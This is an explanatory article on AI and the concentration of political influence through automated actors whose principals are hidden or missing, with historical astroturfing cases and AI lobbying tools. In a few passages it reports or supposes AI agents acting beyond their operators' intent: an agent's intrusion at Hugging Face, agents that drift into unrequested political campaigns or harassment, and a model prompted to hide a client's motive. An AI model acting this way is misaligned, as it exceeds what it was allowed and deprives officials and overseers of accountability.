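# Concentration of political influence through AI: automated actors and hidden or missing principals

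## What does it mean for policy to shift without an identifiable principal?

Concentration of political influence through artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that a few people, or software that nobody visibly directs, could shift public policy on a scale that once took a large paid staff, while officials and the public cannot tell who is responsible. The missing party is called the principal, a term from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a digest of American case law, opens with the rule that agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees to be represented by another (the agent), who accepts the role and works under the principal's control. For example, when a homeowner has a broker negotiate the sale of a house, the homeowner is the principal and the broker is the agent.

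Both parties in that rule are persons. To cover AI, the rule has to be broadened so that the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the agent may be human or artificial. A principal is identifiable if officials, the public or a court can name it with reasonable effort. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on who is looking and when. A judge can order a bank to hand over records, which a town clerk cannot do, so a principal who is unknown on the night of a vote may be identifiable two years later.

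### How outsiders reach policymakers

The simplest route to influence is direct lobbying, which means contacting officials, or paying a representative to contact them, to influence a decision. In American federal law, the paying party is the client. Under the U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act*, a lobbyist is an individual whom a client pays, who makes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. When a coalition hires a lobbyist, the client is the coalition and not its individual members, so even a truthful answer to "who is your client?" may not tell an official which people care about the outcome.

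In grassroots lobbying, an organiser prompts members of the public to contact officials about a decision. The eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a US tax regulation, sets a three-part test for charities: the message must refer to specific legislation, take a view on it, and encourage the recipient to act, for instance by giving a legislator's address or supplying a tear-off postcard. An article that praises a pending bill but doesn't encourage readers to act fails the test. Grassroots lobbying isn't dishonest in itself, but it becomes astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, when the organiser presents a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public opinion. American campaigns were doing this with postcards decades before language models existed.

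Agencies, like legislatures, make policy. In the United States they do much of it by notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's written responses. A mass comment campaign is an organised effort to send an agency many similar comments. Its power is easy to overrate. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) draw on their experience of reading and answering such comments in federal jobs, and note that the governing statute does not oblige agencies to weigh how many arrive. The substance of the distinct arguments is what counts. Comments also fall outside both legal definitions above, because the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* exempts written comments in a public proceeding and the tax test covers only legislation.

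*How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes research by McKay, who traced lobbyists' comments on health care directly into the wording of legislative amendments. Campaign contributions from the same groups to particular senators on the committee raised the amendments' chances of passing.

### What AI adds

A large language model is an AI model trained on text to write and interpret language. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email or a web browser.

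In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying* that AI's potential to target lobbying was a greater worry than a flood of letters. Good lobbyists pair a well-made message with knowledge of whom to send it to, such as a committee member who is undecided or one who has sway over the leadership but few people competing for their attention. An AI system that had learned the political network could supply that knowledge quickly, before opinion on an issue had settled. It could also do so in many places at once, whereas lobbying firms tend to stay within one state because law and procedure vary so much. They also thought the use of AI would be hard to detect, particularly where it guided human lobbyists.

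They conceded that the best strategy would still need insiders who can walk the halls of a legislature, and people to supply the money. Agents now send messages, browse websites and make phone calls for the people who run them (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, *Who Owns This Agent?*, 2026), so AI can carry out more of a campaign instead of only advising on it. A campaign contribution still has to come from somebody's account, so following the money is one of the better ways to trace a principal.

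The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an AI agent and gives it its task. Attribution means establishing who is behind a message or an action. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution more narrowly, as finding the operator who deployed an agent from something the agent did. They argue that this is difficult because the evidence is split between different parties. The person on the receiving end sees what the agent did, but not which company's model it runs on or whose account pays for it. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to an account, but can't see what the agent did in the outside world. In 2026, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. Until the two investigations connected, it was not clear that the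 evaluation had produced the attack.

Identifying the operator of a political AI agent may not reveal who wanted the policy. If a consultant runs the agent for a client, tracing the agent leads only to the consultant's account.

### One vote, three explanations

Suppose a town council is about to vote on a rule requiring a second staircase in every apartment building above three storeys. In the two weeks before the vote, the councillors receive 600 emails that appear to come from residents. Nearly all oppose the rule, and no two are worded alike. The rule fails three to two. The councillors would see the same emails under any of the following explanations.

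The principal may exist but be hiding. A builder who owns four lots in the town opposes the rule but does not want her name attached to a campaign against a fire-safety measure. She sets up an agent, instructs it to write objections in residents' names, and tells nobody. She is both principal and operator, and she made every important choice, so identifying her is a practical problem of getting hold of the account records. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) sets out contract law's terms for degrees of hiding. A principal is unidentified when the other side knows it is dealing with an agent but not whose, and undisclosed when the other side does not know that there is a principal at all. A councillor who reads an email from an apparent neighbour has no reason to ask who is behind it, as she would if she met a lobbyist for an unnamed client.

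Responsibility may instead be divided among several parties, each of which can truthfully say it played a small part. Suppose the builder hires a consultant to "show local opposition". The consultant rents an advocacy platform, which drafts the letters with a language model rented from a model provider. Some letters go out over the names of people who never agreed. The builder asked for opposition but never mentioned forgery. The consultant picked the targets but did not read the letters, the platform's engineers wrote default settings for customers in general, and nobody at the model provider has heard of the town. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a consultant took credit for a campaign that sent more than 20,000 comments through one AI-powered platform. When staff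 checked a small sample of the named senders, at least three said they had written nothing.

Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that the companies that design and market AI agents persistently influence what an agent does while it purports to act for its user, though this influence is obscured and incomplete. Lee calls these companies shadow principals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers agents that spawn copies of themselves and delegate to other companies' models, and compares the problem of connecting their acts to particular humans with problems that courts already face in corporate, agency and conspiracy law. In cases like these, several contributors can be identified, but none of them carried out the whole act.

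Or perhaps nobody decided to oppose the staircase rule. A property company might give an agent an email account, a browser and the task of shortening the wait for its building permits. The agent finds the rule, which would add a round of plan review, and starts writing to councillors and urging residents to object. The company's managers learn about the campaign from the newspaper. Chocron and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which agents working on long tasks may derive intermediate goals that their operators never specified. In their commercial example, an agent told to reduce customer cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work, and its messages escalate into harassment.

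Even if nobody chose the political act, somebody set up the agent, and that operator may be easy to find. Lack of intent does not settle whether the operator is legally responsible for the result. The company also has a strong incentive to claim that nobody chose the act, whether or not that is true, since a manager who wanted the rule defeated could blame the software. And if a manager notices the emails in the first week and lets them continue, a person has then chosen the act.

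### Reach, concealment and undirected action

The risk combines three claims that need separate proof: that AI gives a small group more reach, that it helps hide the group, and that an agent may act politically with no one directing it. Any of these can be true while the others are false. A trade association that uses AI to write to every state legislature under its own letterhead gains reach without hiding its role. A builder who conceals herself behind AI-written letters could have done so just as well by paying students to write them. A property company's agent that acts politically without direction might still sign every email with the company's name.

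Evidence on reach has to be comparative. It would show how much staff, money and time a campaign of a given size took before and after AI, how many legislatures or agencies one team can work at once, and whether any decisions came out differently. Message counts alone are poor evidence, and until recently the official American counts were easy to inflate. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone who attached a file to a comment on the federal comment website could declare how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that figure to the public total. They tried it, and a count of 310 rose to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed revision of federal grant rules, when the true figure was a little over 164,000. In September 2026, the agency that runs the site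 removed the question about how many people a comment represented.

AI concentrates political influence only if those who already have resources gain more from it than everyone else. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) raises the possibility that well-resourced groups could overwhelm public consultations with swarms of agents, but also that citizens' groups could gain strength from widely available agents that draft policy proposals and manage campaigns. A finding that AI makes lobbying cheaper would therefore not be enough to show that influence is becoming more concentrated.

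The useful evidence on concealment is whether competent investigators can name the principal, how long they take, and whether the same search would have gone better against a campaign that people had run by hand. The difference between the two kinds of campaign may be smaller than expected. Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, because they use many of the same accounts and networks, and that existing methods of investigation are good enough for a single incident. They doubt that investigators can keep up, because each incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations and agents generate incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them. If the same is true in politics, AI would protect hidden sponsors mainly by giving investigators too many cases.

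Undirected action is the hardest of these claims to check from outside, because the proof is in private records of what the operator instructed, what steps the agent took, and whether a person saw and approved the political step. Nay (2023) raised an early version of this concern in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*. He expected AI to begin by assisting human lobbyists and warned of a "slow creep" towards less human oversight, both in judging policy ideas and in writing about them, even if the agents had no power-seeking goals of their own. The Hugging Face intrusion is firmer evidence than this forecast that agents can do harm their operator never intended, but its target was a company's computer systems, so it provides little evidence about whether agents would drift into politics.

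### Open advocacy and election deepfakes

A principal can use AI to write to an official and remain identifiable. For example, a tenants' group is still identifiable if it has a model polish its letter, signs the result and discloses its funding sources to anyone who asks. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), which examines campaigns that supply real people with AI-written messages to post, similarly suggests that as drafting tools become ubiquitous, the core moral concern may be deception about the source of the influence, and AI authorship may matter less.

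The Contrarian's opinion piece *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'* describes a more borderline case. The writer visited the website of a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities and typed 14 words thanking California's attorney general for trying to block a merger of two film studios. The site returned a draft in the writer's name that urged the attorney general to drop his opposition and included a memory of hardship the writer had never described. The site lets senders review a draft before it goes out. The group's co-founder calls the letters "AI-assisted" but would not say who pays for the campaign. This is one person's account of one visit, but it describes two separate faults. A careful sender could have caught the reversed opinion, but neither the sender nor the attorney general could have learned who funded the campaign by reading the letter.

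Election deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video imitating a real person to sway voters, differ from the staircase case because they must persuade a large audience by a known date, and rival campaigns have strong reasons to expose them. The staircase rule had five voters, and changing one mind would have reversed the result. There may also have been no organised group on the other side to ask where the emails came from. The distinction is less clear for ballot measures. In a referendum, the tax rule in the eCFR treats the general public of the place as the legislature, so a leaflet that takes a side counts as direct lobbying.

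## What limited small groups' influence before AI?

Before language models, the builder who wanted to defeat the staircase rule would have needed help. Writing 600 different letters would have taken several people the full two weeks before the vote. Somebody would also have had to collect residents' names and find out which of the five councillors was undecided. Each helper would have cost money, and most would have learned something about who was paying.

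Before AI, two things limited what a few people could do. The first was labour, because a campaign needed writers, canvassers, lobbyists and clerks, who had to be paid and could refuse the work, leak it to a reporter or testify about it later. (Officials can also refuse to carry out a policy, but that is a check inside government.) The second was visibility, because a large operation left traces such as payrolls, invoices, letters with identical sentences, and witnesses. The workers produced most of these traces, so an organiser who managed with a smaller staff saved on wages and also left fewer witnesses.

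These limits made influence more expensive, but it remained unequal because anyone with enough money could still pay for the labour and hope to avoid exposure.

### Olson's argument about small groups

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often organise when much larger ones don't. A policy benefits everyone it covers, whether or not they helped to win it. Suppose winning is worth V to the whole group, one member receives a fraction F of that benefit, and the campaign costs C. If F × V is greater than C, that member gains by paying for the entire campaign.

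In the staircase example, say a campaign costs $20,000 and the builder would save $400,000 if the rule failed. She can pay for it herself and still come out $380,000 ahead. Suppose 10,000 residents each value the safer buildings at $50. Their combined stake is $500,000, more than hers, but no resident would spend $20,000 to protect $50. They could cover the cost by giving $2 each, but each knows that her own $2 won't decide the matter and that she will get the safer buildings anyway if the others pay. As a result, the residents may send nobody to the meeting.

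The same reasoning predicts how much a group will spend. A member who receives a fraction F of the group's benefit will add another dollar only while that dollar raises the total benefit by at least 1/F dollars. This threshold is $2 for a company that receives half the benefit and $1,000 for a person who receives a thousandth of it. Small groups therefore also spend less than would be best for them, but their shortfall is much smaller than that of large groups, and their largest members tend to pay most of the cost. Olson thought that large groups could organise if they offered something only members receive, such as insurance or a professional journal, or if they could compel people to join. Their lobbying is then a by-product of an organisation that people joined for other reasons.

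As Olson recognised, the theory is weaker for causes that people support out of conviction. Many people write to officials without expecting their own letter to matter. The theory also doesn't explain which organised groups win. But it does identify what a small, rich group lacks. Such a group can afford lobbyists but can't show an official thousands of voters who agree with it, although it can pay for astroturfing to make it look as if they exist.

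Four American campaigns, from 1935 to 2017, show how the limits worked in practice. All four were exposed, so they help explain how exposure happens but are little help in estimating how often. The set leaves out campaigns that nobody discovered and any that collapsed because staff refused to take part.

### The utility telegrams of 1935

In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to break up the holding companies that dominated American electricity. A holding company owns controlling shares in other companies. By the end of the 1920s, nine of them controlled the utilities that produced three-quarters of the country's power, according to a HistoryNet article adapted from a book by John A. Riggs. The bill's most disputed clause, known as the "death sentence", would have let a federal commission abolish any holding company that controlled more than one geographically connected system.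 The Senate kept the clause by a single vote.

The utilities urged their shareholders to write to Congress. Beito (2018), in *New Deal Mass Surveillance*, reports more than 800,000 letters and telegrams by the end of June. Many shareholders had real money at stake, but some of the messages were fraudulent. Denis Driscoll, a Pennsylvania congressman, received over 800 telegrams from Warren, a small town in his district. Nearly three-quarters of the senders had names from the early part of the alphabet, and many of them denied having sent anything.

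On July 16 the manager of a telegraph office in Warren told a Senate committee that a holding company's representative had written telegrams, put names from a city directory on 1,300 of them and paid to send them. *Utility Companies*, a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describes the testimony. The company was Associated Gas & Electric, and Time reported that its Warren representative admitted sending hundreds of unauthorised telegrams. The company also paid messengers three cents per signature, and one of them, 19-year-old Elmer Danielson, had to explain to the senators what he had told the people who signed.

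A salesman, some messengers and the staff of a telegraph office did the work, and several of them later testified because the committee's chairman, Senator Hugo Black of Alabama, could compel them to. He used subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and threatened those who resisted with prosecution for contempt. The search was still difficult because Associated Gas & Electric had destroyed records and its president, Howard Hopson, evaded the committee's investigators for two weeks.

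Black then went much further. Federal rules required telegraph companies to keep copies of the messages they sent, and he demanded to search all those that had passed through Washington over seven months. Western Union refused, so he obtained an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Beito finds it plausible that staff read some five million private telegrams, including those of journalists and members of Congress. The search caused a public backlash, and court rulings in 1936 limited the committee's powers. The mass search did not identify the principal in Warren, since it began only in October, months after ordinary testimony had exposed that fraud. It is also a warning about how far a hunt for hidden sponsors can spread.

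Accounts differ on how much of the campaign was fake. According to the U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation*, Black proved that private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams. Wendell Willkie, the utility executive who led the opposition to the bill, replied that the fakes were a tiny fraction of the protests. Both could be true, since 15,000 is less than 2 percent of 800,000, and a company can pay for a telegram that its signer agrees with.

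The House had already changed the bill by the time of the hearings. On July 2, two weeks before the telegraph manager testified, it voted 258 to 147 to replace the Senate's text with a version that left out the death sentence, according to *74th Congress > House > Vote 72* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. On August 1, with the fraud now public, the House still refused to accept the Senate's clause, by 209 to 155 (Voteview, *74th Congress > House > Vote 95*). The margin had halved, but the two votes were on different questions, so the exposure of the fraud may not have been the reason.

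Later that month the House accepted a compromise that still broke up many of the large holding companies. HistoryNet gives much of the credit to Roosevelt, who had a popular tax bill delayed to keep Congress in session until the two chambers agreed. The Senate's history also credits the inquiry with the first congressional system of lobbyist registration, a forerunner of the 1946 statute that the Supreme Court read narrowly in *United States v. Harriss*.

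### The Microsoft letters of 2001

In 2001, Microsoft was awaiting a court hearing on its punishment for illegally maintaining a monopoly in computer operating systems. The Justice Department and 18 states had sued the company, and the states' attorneys general began receiving letters from citizens asking them to go easy on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Lobbyists Tied to Microsoft Wrote Citizens' Letters* (2001) describes how Americans for Technology Leadership, which took money from Microsoft but would not say how much, produced many of these letters. Its callers first told residents they were conducting a poll. Residents who sided with Microsoft then received a finished letter to sign, with stamped and addressed envelopes.

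This was deliberately labour-intensive. Organisers knew that officials discount pre-printed mail, so they varied the stationery, typefaces, colours and wording. A consultant told the newspaper that such campaigns typically cost $25 to $75 for each letter from an ordinary citizen. At 100 letters for each of the 18 states, the total would be $45,000 to $135,000. The reporters expected the price per letter to be near the top of the range because every letter was different.

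The writers still saved work by reusing sentences, and officials noticed the same wording in letters from different people. Four of the letters sent to Iowa, for example, called competition and innovation "the twin hallmarks of the technology industry". When reporters asked the group's director, Jim Prendergast, about the phone calls, he first said that supporters had received only a few bullet points. When asked why some phrases were identical, he conceded that his organisation had written the letters. Writing each letter from scratch would have removed this clue but required more writers.

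An earlier, cruder batch from another group that Microsoft supported consisted of letters that were identical except for the signature. Two sent to Utah had the typed names of dead people, which relatives had crossed out before signing their own. Deseret News reported that about 350 of roughly 400 letters to Utah's attorney general had the same wording on the same stationery.

Most of the senders in this campaign were real people, and the callers had at least asked for their opinion, but the letters did not mention the sponsor. Some residents believed that their state was asking for their views. Minnesota's attorney general wrote back to the senders to explain his position, and a few senders apologised. The campaign was exposed before the hearing on penalties, when the states could still disregard the letters, and state officials said that the letters would not sway them.

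### The forged letters of 2009

In June 2009 the House was about to vote on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions. Tom Perriello, a first-term congressman from Virginia, received forged letters that appeared to come from local branches of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and from groups for women, older people, veterans and Hispanic residents. *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), the record of an October 2009 hearing by the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, includes sworn testimony about where the letters came from.

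Coal companies funded a trade association, the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity. The association hired a public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, and Hawthorn hired Bonner & Associates, which specialised in gathering letters from community groups. One of Bonner's temporary workers fabricated five letters from the NAACP on his first day, June 12. Bonner sent 58 letters in all. It identified 12 of them as false, and the coal association's lawyers later questioned two more.

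Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner's Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009) reported that the contract between Hawthorn and Bonner was verbal, though an email survived in which Hawthorn listed seven Democrats it thought it could pressure. Jack Bonner, the firm's founder, told the hearing that the contract was worth $43,500. That would have been $750 for each letter sent, but the coal association refused to pay once it learned of the fraud. The price reflects that the firm was supposed to deliver the support of established organisations that a congressman already knew.

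Those organisations had officials' trust, which the coal companies couldn't easily produce for themselves. The American Association of University Women, whose name appeared on one of the forgeries, had about 100,000 members and a small team of lobbyists. Its policy director, Lisa Maatz, told the committee that groups like hers spent a fraction of what the coal association did, and that their strength lay in officials' trust that letters from members were real. A forger who uses such a group's letterhead exploits that trust, which is the larger side's only advantage under Olson's argument.

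Bonner's supervisors discovered the fraud on June 22 or 23, before the House vote on June 26. The firm contacted the groups whose names it had used, but did not call the congressional offices until July 1 or speak to staff there until July 13. Perriello learned of the first forgery after the vote, from a Hispanic community network that Bonner had contacted. His staff then noticed similar wording in other letters and found the five forged in the NAACP's name. The labour limit worked in that people inside the firm noticed the fraud, and the visibility limit worked in that shared phrasing helped his staff find more forgeries, but both worked too late for the vote. Perriello supported the bill anyway, as Grist (2009) reported, and it passed the House, but he was one of three members who had received forgeries.

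Witnesses and the committee's chairman, Edward Markey, disagreed about who was responsible. Bonner blamed one rogue employee who had ignored his instructions. Markey blamed a lack of oversight and asked why nobody had wondered how a new worker obtained five letters in a day. Perriello said such campaigns often had six or seven layers between the sponsor and the person who forged a letter. He had worked on war crimes prosecutions and compared the problem with command responsibility, which asks whether a superior knew or should have known about a subordinate's crimes. Human staff can refuse to commit fraud, but a temporary worker under pressure for results may also commit it without orders.

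### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Net neutrality rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging more to deliver them faster. When the FCC proposed repealing its rules in 2017, the agency received more than 22 million public comments. An investigation published in May 2021 by Letitia James, New York's attorney general, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

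Those 18 million comments came from three main sources. A broadband industry campaign generated more than 8.5 million supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it, about 35 percent of all the comments the agency received. Investigators could not identify who sent another 1.6 million supporting net neutrality, many of which gave postal addresses outside the United States.

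The industry campaign ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T and Comcast. It spent $8.5 million on lobbying against net neutrality, and three of the country's largest broadband companies supplied most of that, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. The nonprofit used $4.2 million of the money to generate comments. This funding follows the pattern Olson predicted, in which a few members with large stakes pay for a campaign that benefits the whole industry.

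Other nonprofits set up pages where the public could comment, but these attracted few people. The campaign relied instead on six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) notes that they were supposed to win people's support with prizes such as gift cards, but they invented the support instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* follows one branch of the campaign, in which Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm. The advertising firm claimed that 1.5 million people had agreed to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million of their names from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign.

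Reporters at BuzzFeed News had uncovered much of this by 2019, but the attorney general could issue subpoenas. Her investigators obtained the campaign's internal documents, which showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The investigators also checked the contractors' claims of consent against the names in the comments, which led them to the stolen data. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay more than $4.4 million and to change how they run such campaigns.

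James's office identified the industry group that paid for the campaign and found that the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. It found no evidence that the broadband companies behind the group directly knew the comments were fake, and concluded that the companies had not broken New York law. These findings came more than three years after the FCC had repealed the rules. The comments did not necessarily cause the repeal, because the agency had proposed it before the flood of comments arrived and, as Marcum and Paine point out, agencies do not have to side with the majority of commenters. But an official who has already made up his mind may still find it useful to point to millions of apparent supporters, and the campaign's own documents suggest that this was the purpose.

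### What software had already changed

Discussions of AI and public comment often cite the 2017 case first, but it did not depend on language models. One student using simple automation fell less than a million comments short of matching a $4.2 million campaign. By then, the labour of filling in and submitting forms was almost no limit. The case is poor evidence of what AI adds, because an agency that counted comments already had no defence against automated submissions.

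It is more useful as evidence about how visible a campaign's backers are. The industry campaign left documents because it needed contractors, who had to report to the people paying them. The other two operations had no known chain of contractors to trace. Investigators identified the student behind one but not the source of the other's 1.6 million comments. Three operations are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the principal behind a very large campaign can remain unidentified even after a long investigation by an office with legal powers.

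Prices in the four cases suggest that names in bulk were never very costly, but that varied letters from real citizens and the support of known organisations remained expensive. The broadband group paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. In 1935, a messenger was paid three cents for a signature, roughly the same amount after inflation, although the company also had to pay to send the telegram. A varied letter from a real citizen cost $25 to $75 in 2001, and the support of a known organisation cost hundreds of dollars a letter in 2009. Real agreement took so long to obtain that contractors forged it in both 2009 and 2017.

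In 2017 an ordinary program could submit the same text millions of times, or shuffle stock phrases to disguise the repetition. But people were still needed to write a separate argument for each sender, work out which legislator was undecided, and answer sensibly when that legislator's office wrote back. Officials were most likely to take this kind of work seriously.

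## How can AI do the work of a lobbying operation?

Running a lobbying campaign means following bills, judging how each would affect the client, drafting amendments, finding an official who might be persuaded, writing to officials, and answering their replies. In 2023 lobbyists were still trying AI out on peripheral parts of this work. One told Bloomberg Government, in *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, that his firm used it for early drafts and policy research, and warned against becoming lazy or over-reliant. By 2026 software could do much of the reading and writing, but people still had to decide what the client wanted, catch mistakes, and gain access to officials.

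### Following bills

A company that does business across the United States has to watch fifty state legislatures as well as Congress. State Affairs, which sells tracking software to lobbyists, advertises that its AI filters more than 200,000 bills down to the ones that matter to a client and sends alerts in under five minutes. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many relevant bills the filter misses.

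A rival product, FiscalNote's PolicyNote, sends notices of new bills and executive actions, helps with drafting, and forecasts what will happen to a bill (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). People without a budget for such products can build something simpler. Zachary Florman, a congresswoman's communications director, spent part of a recess building a bot that tracks action on the House floor in real time (Roll Call, 2026). Floor action is public, so a lobbyist or a tenants' group could do the same.

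Gongwer, a news service that covers the Ohio statehouse, concludes that clients no longer need lobbyists for information, since an in-house team can find a bill's main provisions in minutes. It argues that lobbyists can still sell their judgment. Lobbyists have an interest in this being true, but it depends on how well software can judge.

### Judging what a bill would do to a client

An alert is useful only if the bill affects the client. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay 2023) was an early test of whether a language model could judge this. Nay gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, and a company's description of its business from its annual filing to the financial regulator. He asked whether the bill was potentially relevant to the company, and the model had to answer yes or no, explain its reasoning,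 and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Nay compared the answers with the correct labels for 485 pairs of bills and companies.

Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 70.9 percent of the time. The model was right 75.1 percent of the time, or about 20 more correct answers out of 485. Its immediate predecessor, text-davinci-002, was right only 52.2 percent of the time. Nay took this improvement as a sign that models would keep getting better at lobbying tasks. He also called the newer model relatively well calibrated, but it seems overconfident. It gave a confidence score above 90 for 433 of the 485 pairs and was right on 79 percent of them.

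Both models are long obsolete, and Nay deliberately gave them little information, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current system could do with the full text of a bill and a client's internal accounts. The letters the model wrote are more instructive. One of the bills would have required Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices. Writing on behalf of the drug company Alkermes, the model supported the bill and asked for extra incentives for companies to negotiate, a position that a drug company would be unlikely to pay a lobbyist to promote.

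Nay then added to the prompt that the company generally did not want regulation and wanted to maximise its profits. The letter was to propose changes that served those aims but present them as serving broader ones. In its next attempt, the model asked the government to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when it negotiated, which is an argument for higher prices. A person had to tell the model both what the client wanted and to hide the motive. Those instructions would also be good evidence of who the principal was, if an investigator could obtain them.

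Legislators have found current chatbots useful for related work, though the chatbots need some of the same supervision. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican state representative, told KMUW (*Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, 2026) that he pastes in language from a bill and asks which other states have enacted it. A lobbyist could use the same comparison to learn how a rule had affected companies elsewhere. But chatbots have also given Hoheisel invented information, especially about court cases, and he urges colleagues to "double and triple check their work". A lobbyist who cites a court case that doesn't exist may lose the trust of an office she will need again.

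### Drafting amendments

Specialised tools now write legislative text as well as summarise it. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used one to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The tool searches documents and generates text meant to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which restricts what the Senate can pass through a special budget procedure. Experienced staff usually do this work, because a provision that breaks the rule can be struck from the bill.

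AI can produce many drafts, but their quality is much less certain. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) summarises a Politico investigation of the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn House members' proposals into legal text. Congressional staff and outside groups have been sending the office bills drafted with Claude and ChatGPT. One person who has advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than writing the bills from scratch would take.

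The mistakes are small, but they can change who benefits. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether funding should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A credit reduces the tax owed, while a deduction reduces only taxable income, so a company that wanted a $1 million credit and got a $1 million deduction would lose most of the value. Another person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. AI drafts also cite the wrong statutes. Lobbyists who cannot recognise these errors still need a lawyer to check the draft.

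The evidence that AI has already sharply increased the office's workload is weaker than the headline suggests. Politico cited a 72 percent rise in requests, but that figure compares only the first 60 days of the current Congress with the same period of the last one. Over the first 13 months, requests rose by 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239. Warren Burke, who heads the office, testified in March 2026 that he was preparing for AI to add to the workload. He also said that outside text often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a human or a computer wrote it.

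Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on. Smaller AI contributions would be hard to spot, since one staffer said people who use AI tend not to talk about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that House rules don't prohibit writing legislative material with AI. An outside group that drafts a good bill with AI still needs a member of Congress to introduce it.

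### Small changes that serve one interest

AI drafting could matter most for changes that almost nobody reads. The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term microlegislation for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in unexpected ways. Sanders and Schneier's essay for Schneier on Security gives the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Similarly, if the council changed the staircase rule from "above three storeys" to "above four", a builder planning four-storey blocks would escape the rule without having to defeat it.

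Sanders and Schneier described how AI could search for such changes systematically. A developer would first train an existing language model further on past amendments and the bills they amended, so that it could generate a very large number of small edits. The model would also predict whether a human reader would notice what each edit did, because an unnoticed change is less likely to be opposed. A financial model would then estimate what each edit was worth to the client. A third model, of the relationships among legislators, lobbyists and other groups, would estimate which actions were most likely to get the best edits adopted. It might calculate, for example, the chance that a contribution of a given size would change one legislator's vote.

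A team of lobbyists can spend days or weeks generating and comparing alternatives of this kind for one client. The proposed system would do it almost instantly, for any number of bills in any legislature. Sanders and Schneier acknowledged in 2023 that this was still hypothetical, and that the financial step was the hardest because it would require turning legal wording into figures that an economic model could use. The drafting errors in Congress suggest that this difficulty is serious, since a system that confuses a credit with a deduction would badly misprice an amendment. Each edit also needs a legislator willing to propose it, so a long list of profitable amendments is of limited use to a lobbyist who can get only a few introduced.

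The argument builds on McKay's research into how lobbyists' comments became amendments to the American health reform of 2009. Her data covered nearly 900 interest groups that wrote to the Senate Finance Committee. *Buying Amendments?* (McKay 2019) argues that contributions are more likely to bring a group success when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention. A minor committee amendment fits well because one senator can offer it, one group may collect the benefit, and few outsiders will read it. The relationship between contributions and success was particularly strong for amendments that senators offered in committee.

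Donors may give to senators who already agree with them, so the relationship does not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. McKay concluded that groups' victories are "sometimes connected" to contributions. Sanders and Schneier went further and treated her work as a demonstration that computer models can predict what will happen to an amendment. Finding a pattern in one committee's past decisions is easier than predicting its next decision, let alone those of a different legislature.

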